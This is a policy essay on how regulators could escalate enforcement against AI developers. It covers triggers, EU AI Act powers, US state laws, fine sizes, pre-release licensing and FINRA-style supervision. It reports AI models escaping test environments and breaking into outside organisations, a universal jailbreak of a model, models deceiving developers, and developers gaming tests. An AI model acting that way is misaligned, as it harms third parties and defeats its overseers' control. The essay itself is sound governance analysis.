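Capital is a workable trigger because every bank reports it regularly under the same rules, and because it can fall through several levels. It also roughly measures how much a bank can lose before it fails, which is what the regulator cares about. A bank can escape the restrictions by raising more capital.

No measurement of an AI developer has all these properties. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is more like measuring a bank's size than its capital, since it suggests how much harm a failure might do but not how well the developer has guarded against one. A closer equivalent to bank capital would compare the model's abilities with the developer's safeguards.

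A regulator might, for example, measure how long skilled testers need to get past a model's refusals to help with biological weapons. It could require the most capable models to withstand 200 hours of attempts. If a model fell short, its developer would have to submit a plan, and if it lasted less than 50 hours, the developer would have to restrict access. But the result would depend on the testers' skill, and one newly discovered trick could cut the figure from 200 hours to one hour overnight. As in a bank run, there would be no time for the intermediate steps.

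**Capability results** can give the earliest warning, because a developer can test a model during training. They are a good reason to require stronger safeguards but not to punish the developer, who may have broken no rule by building a capable model. Developers may train models to do well on known tests, or avoid tests that might bring them under stricter rules.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, October 2026) simulates a market with six AI developers, a testing body, customers, investors, the media and a regulator. The regulator can see public scores and incident reports but not the models' true abilities. It responds with progressively stronger interventions, with a waiting period between them.

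The experiment varies the secrecy of the tests, not the regulator's approach, so it does not test whether such a ladder works. Secret tests narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. This suggests that secrecy alone may not make a test a reliable trigger. Dave and colleagues treat their results as hypotheses for others to investigate. Researchers could study escalation with a similar simulation that varies the order of the sanctions or the length of the waiting period.

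**Incidents** are firmer evidence because something has already gone wrong, but this also means they come late. Smaller incidents can still reveal a weakness before it causes a disaster, as when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked another company in July 2026. But if every report automatically led to a fine, developers would report less. A serious incident could instead trigger an immediate inspection, and regulators could sanction developers that concealed the incident or failed to fix its cause.

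Security failures suit automatic triggers better. A regulator can hire hackers to try to steal a model's weights, set a deadline for fixing any vulnerability they find, and repeat the attack to check the fix. The developer can leave the higher tier of supervision by passing the repeat test. But even perfect protection against theft would not make a dangerous model safe to release.

**Missed deadlines** can also be triggers, and they do not require officials to measure danger again. Suppose a rule required a public order for any urgent finding still open after 12 months. Silicon Valley Bank received two urgent findings on liquidity in November 2021, so the order would have been due in November 2022, four months before the bank failed. The deadline for an AI developer would need to be much shorter because AI models change so quickly. Supervisors might respond to such a rule by issuing fewer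 findings or closing them too soon, so outside auditors would need to check for both.

A law can also combine a trigger with judgment. The Fed's low rating of Silicon Valley Bank's governance created a presumption that the Fed would take informal enforcement action, but supervisors were still drafting the agreement when the bank failed. To keep inaction from delaying escalation, an AI law could make escalation automatic after a set number of days unless a named official signed a written reason for waiting, similar to the exception to the 90-day rule for banks.

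### When the first offence could be a catastrophe

An enforcement ladder depends on the regulator getting another chance after a firm's first serious offence. That is a reasonable assumption for a restaurant with a dirty kitchen, and usually for a bank. It is much less reasonable if a model could help someone start a pandemic, or if a thief could copy its weights and share them online, because revoking the developer's licence afterwards would not undo the harm.

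The threat of punishment also works less well for very large harms, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. A developer worth $500 billion would lose at most $500 billion whether it caused $1 trillion or $10 trillion of damage, though its managers may still care about the difference.

Ayres and Braithwaite leave some room for starting with tougher measures, since they only presume that persuasion should come first, and Baldwin and Black would skip the milder measures when a risk could be catastrophic. But even a harsh response to the first breach comes too late if that breach causes the catastrophe.

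The regulator would therefore have to act before the most dangerous models are released. Anderljung and colleagues consider two ways of enforcing safety standards: giving a supervisor the power to punish breaches, and requiring a licence to release, and perhaps also to develop, frontier models. With licensing, the regulator could allow unrestricted release, require particular safeguards, or refuse permission. They also want developers to reassess a model after release if significant new information about its abilities emerges.

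Requiring approval changes who gains from delay. Silicon Valley Bank could carry on much as before while supervisors gathered evidence against it. A developer that needs approval has to supply the evidence itself and cannot release the model until the regulator is satisfied, so it has a reason to answer questions quickly.

But an overworked or hostile agency could block a harmless model by not making a decision. A deadline would limit this, as long as missing it did not automatically release an unreviewed model. If the agency missed the deadline, the law could instead let the developer challenge the delay before a court or a more senior official.

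Approval before release would also miss accidents and theft during development unless the licence covered that stage. Regulators would still need the ladder for survivable offences, such as late reports or poor records. How a developer responds to these might show whether officials can trust what it tells them about its most dangerous models.

### The cost of false alarms

Regulators that act before harm occurs will sometimes stop a safe model. Suppose they review 100 models, two of them dangerous, using a test that catches 90 per cent of dangerous models but flags 10 per cent of safe ones. On average, the test flags 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones, so a flagged model has only about a 16 per cent chance of being dangerous.

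Delaying it can still be worthwhile. If the delay would prevent the harm from a dangerous model, the regulator should order it when

chance that the model is dangerous × harm prevented > cost of the delay

If the delay costs $500 million, the harm has to exceed about $3.2 billion to justify it. A serious pandemic would cost far more than that, so the delay would be justified even though about five in six alarms are false.

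A second test can reduce false alarms. If it is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, about 1.6 dangerous models and one safe model will fail both tests, so a model that fails both has a 62 per cent chance of being dangerous. But if regulators stop only the models that fail both, they will miss about twice as many dangerous ones as with a single test. The second test will also help less if both tests have the same flaw.

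Delays can do harm that is hard to measure. If regulators hold back a safe model, it cannot help doctors or find weaknesses in hospital software, and a foreign competitor may release something similar anyway. Officials who repeatedly stop harmless models may also lose the political support they need to stop a dangerous one.

The response should therefore depend on how reliable the trigger is. One failed test could automatically bring a short pause and a second test, since the regulator can easily lift the pause if the alarm was false. A single failure would be a poor reason to revoke a licence automatically. Congress could order banks closed based on a capital ratio partly because very low capital is strong evidence of trouble. Only 30 of the 569 banks in GAO's study had recovered by the end of it, and no test for dangerous AI abilities has a comparable record.

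## What AI regulators can do now, and the first case

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models, require changes, restrict sales and impose fines. By early December it had publicly confirmed using only its power to demand information. American states can do less, and the fines they can seek are tiny compared with the largest developers' revenue.

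### The European ladder

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for these models, starts with persuasion. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues, in which officials and a developer discuss the developer's safety practices, a "first tool of choice". The office held these dialogues for a year before it had any power to punish, and it can use formal powers when dialogue is not enough.

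The first formal step is a request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, officials can ask for the documents the Act requires developers to keep and anything else they need to judge whether a developer complies. The request must set a deadline and warn of the fines for misleading answers. A company may reply through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they send.

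If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), testers may get the model's weights, the systems that host it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers were doing, which removes one drawback of examining a model on the developer's computers.

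The harsher measures are on the European Commission's *Article 93* page. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a developer to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a European representative;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk across the EU;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

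The first item leaves out Article 55, which sets extra duties for the most advanced models. These include reporting serious incidents without undue delay, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains. The Commission can fine a developer that neglects these duties, but it apparently has to evaluate the model before it can require particular safeguards. The third item does not mention an evaluation, so on its face a recall has fewer conditions than a milder measure.

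A developer can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and then close the matter. These commitments resemble the enforcement undertakings in Britain's 2008 Act.

In an emergency, the Commission can order temporary measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case. To do so, it needs both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest and initial evidence that the developer has infringed the Act. As with a British stop notice, officials cannot use this power against a dangerous model whose developer seems to have broken no rule.

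The European Commission's *Article 101* page sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently in one of four ways:

- breaking the Act's rules;
- ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer;
- failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93;
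- refusing access for an evaluation.

The third ground means a developer cannot safely ignore a "request" to withdraw a model. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission generally has five years from the offence to impose a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

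The Commission lacks some useful intermediate sanctions. None of these articles provides a small, fixed penalty for a late report. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally mount up until a firm complies, but it grants only the power to impose fines. American regulators can also install a temporary manager at a nursing home or ban a bank executive, but the Commission has neither power.

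### What American authorities can do

California's SB 53 allows the attorney general to sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish a safety framework, making false statements about its risks, failing to report an incident, and breaking its own framework. The law is close to enforced self-regulation, except that California does not have to approve the framework first.

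New York's RAISE Act will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits.

The table compares the European powers with those in SB 53.

| Response | European Commission | California under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand more information** | Yes, with a deadline | No; developers send set reports |
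| **Test the model** | Yes, with access up to the level of employees | No |
| **Require a fix** | Yes, in some cases after an evaluation | No |
| **Fine** | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation, through a court |
| **Keep a model off the market** | Yes | No |

California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports. A report only has to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a short description. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not authorise the office to require a technical investigation or a follow-up report, although the state's justice department and other agencies have general investigative powers. LawAI recommends letting the office compel records and testimony, examine systems with outside experts and publish its findings.

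The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can already compel evidence. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had confirmed that it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation that began that summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

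The FTC is relying on its power to stop unfair or deceptive practices. This power works better against a company that misled customers about its safeguards than against one that honestly described a dangerous model. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice unless it broke a specific rule. The agency usually has to obtain an order first, and can then seek penalties if the company violates it.

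Prosecutors could try using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. LawAI thinks it arguably applies to developers whose agents break into other organisations' systems. But courts would have to decide how a law about intentional acts applies to a company that did not intend the break-in. LawAI wants Congress to cover developers that recklessly cause unauthorised access.

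The US government imposed one drastic sanction on a developer in 2026, over contract terms rather than a safety breach. Anthropic had refused to let the Department of Defense use its models for domestic mass surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. In March the department declared the company a supply chain risk, gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. A federal appeals court upheld the decision, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Losing government contracts can hurt a company badly, but other developers cannot learn from this sanction which safety failures officials would punish.

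### Would the fines deter a large developer?

The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

A European fine of 3 per cent of a year's turnover equals about 11 days of that year's revenue. But the Act uses the preceding year's turnover, which may be much smaller than current revenue for a fast-growing company. According to the securities filing that Fortune reported on in November, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If its revenue for all of 2025 was four times that, or $5.6 billion, the maximum fine in 2026 would be $168 million. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in that much revenue in about 22 hours.

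Suppose a developer of this size skipped a safety test to release a model early, and this raised its revenue by 10 per cent for one week. It would gain about $129 million, ignoring costs. The table shows how likely the maximum fine would have to be to outweigh that gain under the deterrence condition.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Time to earn it | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, one violation** | $1 million | 8 minutes | Not even certainty is enough |
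| **EU, based on the 2025 estimate** | $168 million | 22 hours | 77% |
| **EU, based on a year at the late-2026 rate** | $2.04 billion | 11 days | 6% |

California would have to prove about 130 separate violations to match the gain. The European fine could deter this developer only if it was likely or if the Commission could base it on a year of high revenue. The Commission would rarely impose the maximum, because it must consider how serious the offence was and how long it lasted. The €15 million alternative matters only for developers with turnover below €500 million.

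Developers may comply with the state laws despite these figures. Braithwaite and Makkai found that the expected cost of punishment did not explain which nursing homes complied, and a lawsuit might damage a developer's reputation more than its finances. Still, a company in a close race would have little financial reason to delay a model to avoid a $1 million fine.

### The incidents and the requests

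OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July 2026. That summer, Anthropic also disclosed that a model under test had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office and the public. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report a May incident involving its agents and RubyGems, a registry of software packages. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

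Euronews reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

Accounts differ on when the EU sent its first information requests to AI developers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic were sent theirs in October. But Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, announced the first requests in an interview published on 26 August, saying that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). *Takeaways for GPAI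 providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives the date as 24 August. A Commission spokesman confirmed that more than 30 companies had received requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

The Commission's own statements therefore establish that it sent its first formal requests in August. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but in August she described questions about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, and she listed the same subjects in October. OpenAI and Anthropic may well have been among the August recipients, with the press learning of it only in October.

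The Commission may also have sent them a second request. Stanciuc reports that the Commission asked for more detail on the breaches and asked whether they had affected European organisations, which goes beyond the subjects Virkkunen described.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not sent the safety questions to every developer, because it had already been in close dialogue with some. This fits responsive regulation, since cooperative companies faced fewer formal demands. Euractiv reports that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request, after which the company risks a fine.

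The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers.

So far the Commission has escalated one step at a time. More than four months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the Bloomberg report. At the growth rate METR measured, models' time horizons would have more than doubled in that time. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because the Commission could not use its powers until August and had no experience with them. Officials may also have secured better safeguards through dialogue, which outsiders cannot easily see.

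### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. Its definition of such a model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Both companies' incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt the Act covers them.

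Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The July speech *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* gives this view some support, because it states that developers must evaluate advanced models and assess their safeguards before placing the models on the EU market. Such a duty would be hard to enforce if nothing that happened before release counted. According to LawAI, some legal scholars take a middle position. They hold that a model intended for the European market must comply with the rules from the start of its development, but that the Commission can enforce them only after launch.

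OpenAI's case is easier to bring within the Act because it involved more than one model. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI argues that a model's indirect contribution to a serious incident is enough to trigger the reporting duty. Once Sol brought the incident within the Act, OpenAI would have had to report the internal model's role too.

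This argument would not help if every model involved were internal. LawAI suggests extending the reporting duty to internal models that have a substantial effect in the EU, but is unsure whether the current Act allows it. Without such a duty, a developer could avoid reporting its most serious incidents because it had not yet released the models responsible.

The Act requires adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, so regulators should expect models to behave dangerously in tests. Punishing incidents that arise during testing might discourage developers from testing. Regulators could distinguish between a model attempting something dangerous, which the test may have been meant to reveal, and a developer failing to contain it.

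Even if the Act applies, the Commission would have to show intent or negligence before imposing a fine. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulation usually relies on people being able to foresee and control the risks of their work, which they are less able to do when AI chooses its own methods. They conclude that supervision after the event becomes an ineffective way to manage risk. Their research, which Microsoft helped to fund, deals mainly with businesses that use AI, but developers also have difficulty foreseeing what such AI will do. Each publicised escape should make it harder for developers to claim they could not have expected one.

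### What counts as a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems, which are products built for particular uses, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. LawAI thinks only one of the four categories, harm to property, could plausibly cover the Hugging Face breach. But "property" seems to mean physical objects, and the breach did not damage any. Under a literal reading of the definition, OpenAI would not have had to report the breach.

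The Commission interprets the term more broadly. Its guidelines treat a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model, such as a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, as a serious incident. LawAI infers that this covers attacks by models as well as attacks on them. The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that OpenAI has signed, also requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches to which their models contributed.

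LawAI finds the broad reading persuasive because regulators need reports of such events to assess systemic risk. But neither the guidelines nor the Code binds the courts. If the Commission fined a company for not reporting a cyberattack, the company could argue that it had followed the Act's wording and was not negligent. A company that had signed the Code would find this harder to argue.

LawAI wants the AI Office to clarify the definition and include near misses that show a material increase in systemic risk. It also suggests protecting companies from sanctions when they report incidents, as aviation regulators do. This could lead to more reports, but complete protection would let a developer escape punishment for reckless testing by reporting it promptly.

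California's law has a similar gap. Under SB 53, developers must report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or a loss of control, only if it causes death or injury. The category for catastrophic risks applies only if there are at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A developer must report that a model deceived it only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, which the developer has to judge for itself.

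LawAI recommends requiring developers to report observable events, such as the theft of an unreleased model or an autonomous cyberattack, whether or not the events cause harm. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would also need reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting by failing to look.

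### Why recall fails when the weights are public

According to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, the Act's market rules cover models that companies supply free of charge as part of a commercial activity, including open models, whose weights anyone can download. The Commission could therefore ask the developer of an open model to withdraw or recall it.

Withdrawal would stop the developer from supplying more copies, and websites that host the model might agree to remove it. A recall would also have to cover the copies people already had, but the developer usually cannot find or disable them. If 100,000 people had downloaded the model and 99.9 per cent of them deleted it, 100 copies would remain. Anyone who kept one could share the model again, including with people outside the EU.

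When a company recalls contaminated food, each packet it recovers is one that nobody can eat. Recovering copies of a model does much less good, because anyone who still has one can make more. The people most likely to keep a dangerous model may also be those who want to misuse it. Asking the developer to release a safer version would not stop them either, because they can remove safeguards.

A recall could still persuade law-abiding businesses to stop using a model with a dangerous defect. It would do much less to stop someone from using a model to help design a pathogen or attack a power grid. To prevent that, the Commission would have to evaluate the model and block its publication before anyone could download the weights. The Commission's emergency power could keep such a model off the market, but only if officials learned about the danger in time and already had evidence of an infringement.

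## Who should do the supervising

The European Commission supervises AI developers using its own officials and legal powers. In the United States, people disagree about whether to create a public agency of this kind, an industry-funded body, or a system of private auditors.

### A public agency

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal AI agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the agency could block model releases from its first day. Wills's proposal for AI supervisors also relies on legal powers over developers.

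The case for a public agency is that it can demand evidence that a company does not want to provide. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out that outside evaluators currently see models only when a company agrees. The evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement and negotiate access again for each release. Those who publish an embarrassing result may therefore lose access to the next model.

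The usual objection to government supervision is that governments lack the skills. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of frontier models or judging developers' safeguards, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). Thomas (2026) says in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year.

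Even at $1 million each, 120 supervisors, enough for six developers, would cost $120 million a year. Anthropic took in that much about every 16 hours in the third quarter of 2026, and a levy on developers could easily cover it. Getting permission to pay so much is harder, since ordinary federal salaries stop at roughly $200,000. Thomas accepts that Congress could exempt an AI agency from the usual pay and procedural rules, but doubts that it would.

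Britain's experience suggests that the skills problem can be overcome. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (a general way around the model's safeguards) and published the result (Gadinis, 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). But OpenAI provided the model voluntarily, and a developer with something to hide might not.

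Any federal AI regulator in the United States would also answer to the White House, according to Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, with an exception for the Federal Reserve.

The government had already shown how it might use such control. That month, export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that both companies considered the demands excessive for the safety problems officials had found. According to Thomas, officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

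These cases show that officials can act against a developer without a specialised agency. They are also an argument for creating one, because published criteria, deadlines and a right to go to court would make arbitrary decisions harder, even if the president could dismiss the agency's head.

### How FINRA works

Many American proposals copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that oversees firms that buy and sell securities for customers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning that the industry it oversees funds and partly runs it, and that it writes and enforces rules for that industry under the oversight of a public agency, here the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

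Most brokerage firms have to join FINRA and pay its fees. Its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and public governors may not have a material business relationship with a member firm. FINRA inspects firms and can fine, suspend or expel members that break the rules. A firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's rules need the SEC's approval, and the SEC can add to them or delete parts.

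The SEC used to have less control over self-regulation. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door and hoping never to use it. After gaps became apparent in how the exchanges regulated themselves, Congress gave the SEC more power in 1975 to review their decisions, change their rules and enforce the law directly.

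Courts may also limit what FINRA can do alone. Expulsion usually forces a firm out of the securities business. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded early in the case that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the merits.

The Cato Institute sees a dilemma for AI in this history. A private body under light government supervision could ban a company's product without being accountable to the public, while one under close supervision would acquire the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. A supporter of a public agency could answer from the same history that Congress took 41 years to strengthen the SEC's control over the exchanges, and that AI regulators may not have that long to correct a weak design.

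### FINRA's record

Research on brokers suggests that FINRA often leaves repeat offenders in the industry. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) studied American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but other firms hired many of them.

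FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, which made this research possible and lets customers check a broker's past. But brokers can ask arbitrators to remove a complaint. Honigsberg and Jacob (2021), in *Deleting Misconduct*, found that brokers who had complaints removed were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. The removals therefore hid warnings that customers could have used.

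The two studies are evidence against the idea that an industry body's expertise is enough to keep known offenders out. They do not show that the SEC would have done better, because neither compares FINRA with a public agency doing the same job.

An AI body would also have far fewer members than FINRA. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so most have little influence over its budget or its board. If six frontier developers funded an AI body, losing one could seriously damage its finances. Thomas expects rivalry to help, because some developer will always gain from strict enforcement of a rule that costs its competitors more. That is plausible where costs differ, but all six might benefit from quick reviews or rules that made it hard for new companies to enter the market.

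### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026 Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a "Standards Body" modelled on FINRA. Demis Hassabis is the chief executive of Google DeepMind, which the body would oversee. It would work as follows:

1. The body sets a group of benchmarks and updates them regularly. A model that reaches certain scores is a frontier model, and its developer is a "Frontier Lab".
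2. Frontier labs voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers look for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, deception and attempts to get around safeguards.
3. Once the tests have proved effective, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States. This could apply to foreign and open models too.

The industry would probably provide most of the money. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. At first, the body would consult the labs when designing tests, then develop the ability to write secret ones. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development.

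Hassabis's proposal starts near the bottom of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid of strategies and allows for moving up. But he does not say who would decide that the tests had proved effective. If the body made that decision, the companies funding it might prefer to keep the tests voluntary.

Fortune (2026) called Hassabis's idea politically astute because the Trump administration had repeatedly ruled out a licensing regime. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised it. Days after Hassabis published it, Bloomberg (via Claims Journal) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC.

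The administration then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation covering companies with state-of-the-art models, but by August the order had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In mid-September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Gadinis reports.

Thomas argues that only Congress can make membership compulsory and the body's rules binding, so even a signed order would have done neither. Until Congress acts, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and have the government buy AI only from companies that follow the body's standards.

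### Can good design protect the public?

Nguyen and colleagues think that a body like FINRA could work, and that its design matters more than the choice of model. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their products before the 2008 crisis. Giving public governors a majority does not fully solve this, because those governors' own interests can change over time. The main conditions they set are:

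- **Separate money.** No AI company pays for writing the standards. Companies can fund shared testing tools, while institutions with a record of serving the public carry out the evaluations.
- **Guaranteed access.** Developers commit money and access to their models, including internal ones, for several years at a time, so that they cannot quietly withdraw either.
- **Rules for secrets.** The body publishes its ratings, gives confidential findings to the developer and classifies details of dangerous abilities. FINRA never had to handle findings like these, which foreign spies would want.
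- **Modest certificates.** The body certifies a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, since a test result can soon be out of date. It also says openly that its early evaluations are provisional.
- **Wider representation.** Allied governments and public interest groups have seats, and the body has protected funding to assess effects on rights such as privacy.

Graham Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, accepts in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* that self-regulatory organisations could have a narrow role in governing AI, but argues that they cannot replace public oversight. He also warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, also considers industry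 self-regulation insufficient.

The two positions overlap, since Nguyen and colleagues also want to keep companies from influencing the standards. They differ on whether rules on money and membership are enough without a strong public regulator behind them. The Council on Foreign Relations proposal leaves open who would punish a developer that broke its promise of access. Without a penalty, a developer that valued its secrets more than the body's approval would have little reason to keep that promise.

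Thomas proposes a public supervisor that could set the industry body a deadline for writing a rule, write the rule itself if the body failed, and punish developers directly. The industry body would handle routine examinations and lighter sanctions, such as extra testing, while the supervisor would concentrate on large fines and suspensions.

This brings back the hiring problem, because a supervisor must understand the industry body's tests to tell whether they are too easy. Thomas thinks the SEC lacks the technical skill and security clearances to do this. He would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

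Thomas's safeguards for the board have a weakness too. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. This should select people companies respect, but it also lets the industry block its toughest critics.

He would fund the body through a levy on companies that sell computing power, so that no single developer had much financial influence over it. This would work less well with Google, which both sells computing power and develops frontier models.

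Some conservatives object to self-regulatory organisations for a different reason. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quotes an earlier article in the newspaper that called them an "administrative state inside the administrative state". The Cato Institute would limit the power of any one body by creating several, each supervised by an existing agency. One for biological risks might answer to the health department, and one for hacking to the federal cybersecurity agency. Either only a public agency could block a model, or a private body's decision would not take effect until the agency had reviewed it.

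Specialised bodies might understand their own subjects better, but a developer could try to have its model assessed by the most lenient one. The Cato Institute wants a common federal minimum standard to limit this problem. A danger such as deception also might not fall within any body's remit.

### Private auditors and certifiers

A law can instead require developers to have outsiders check their work. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Unless the state arranges otherwise, developers will probably choose and pay their own auditors, as companies usually do.

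Annual audits would be infrequent for models whose time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) sets out four levels of assurance, from an audit over a limited period to continuous checking designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. At every level, auditors would need secure access to non-public information. A law that requires only "an audit" could let companies choose the weakest kind.

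In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes voluntary outside checks on AI developers. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. As an incentive, certified developers would be protected from tort lawsuits (claims for compensation) when customers misused their models. They could still face claims under other laws, such as those on consumer protection.

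Ball wants the certifiers to compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, because he thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly. Competition could produce better tests, but it could also reward the least rigorous certifier. Ball includes safeguards against this, and the government would oversee the certifiers.

Whether a developer joins depends on what the legal protection is worth. A developer that expected a 2 per cent chance each year of losing $5 billion in misuse lawsuits would value the protection at about $100 million a year, and would accept certification that cost less than that. But the protection also removes one of the developer's financial reasons to prevent misuse. Certification would make the public safer only if certifiers demanded more care than the fear of lawsuits would have produced.

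Bessent appears to reject this kind of exchange. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he refused to let the government shield AI companies from liability, telling them "we cannot absolve you of responsibility".

Gadinis thinks auditors first need a good standard to audit against. He notes that AI companies already have safety frameworks, outside testers and internal reviews. Microsoft's office for sensitive uses of AI has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. But there is no independent check that each company followed its own process, and no written standard for what the process must include.

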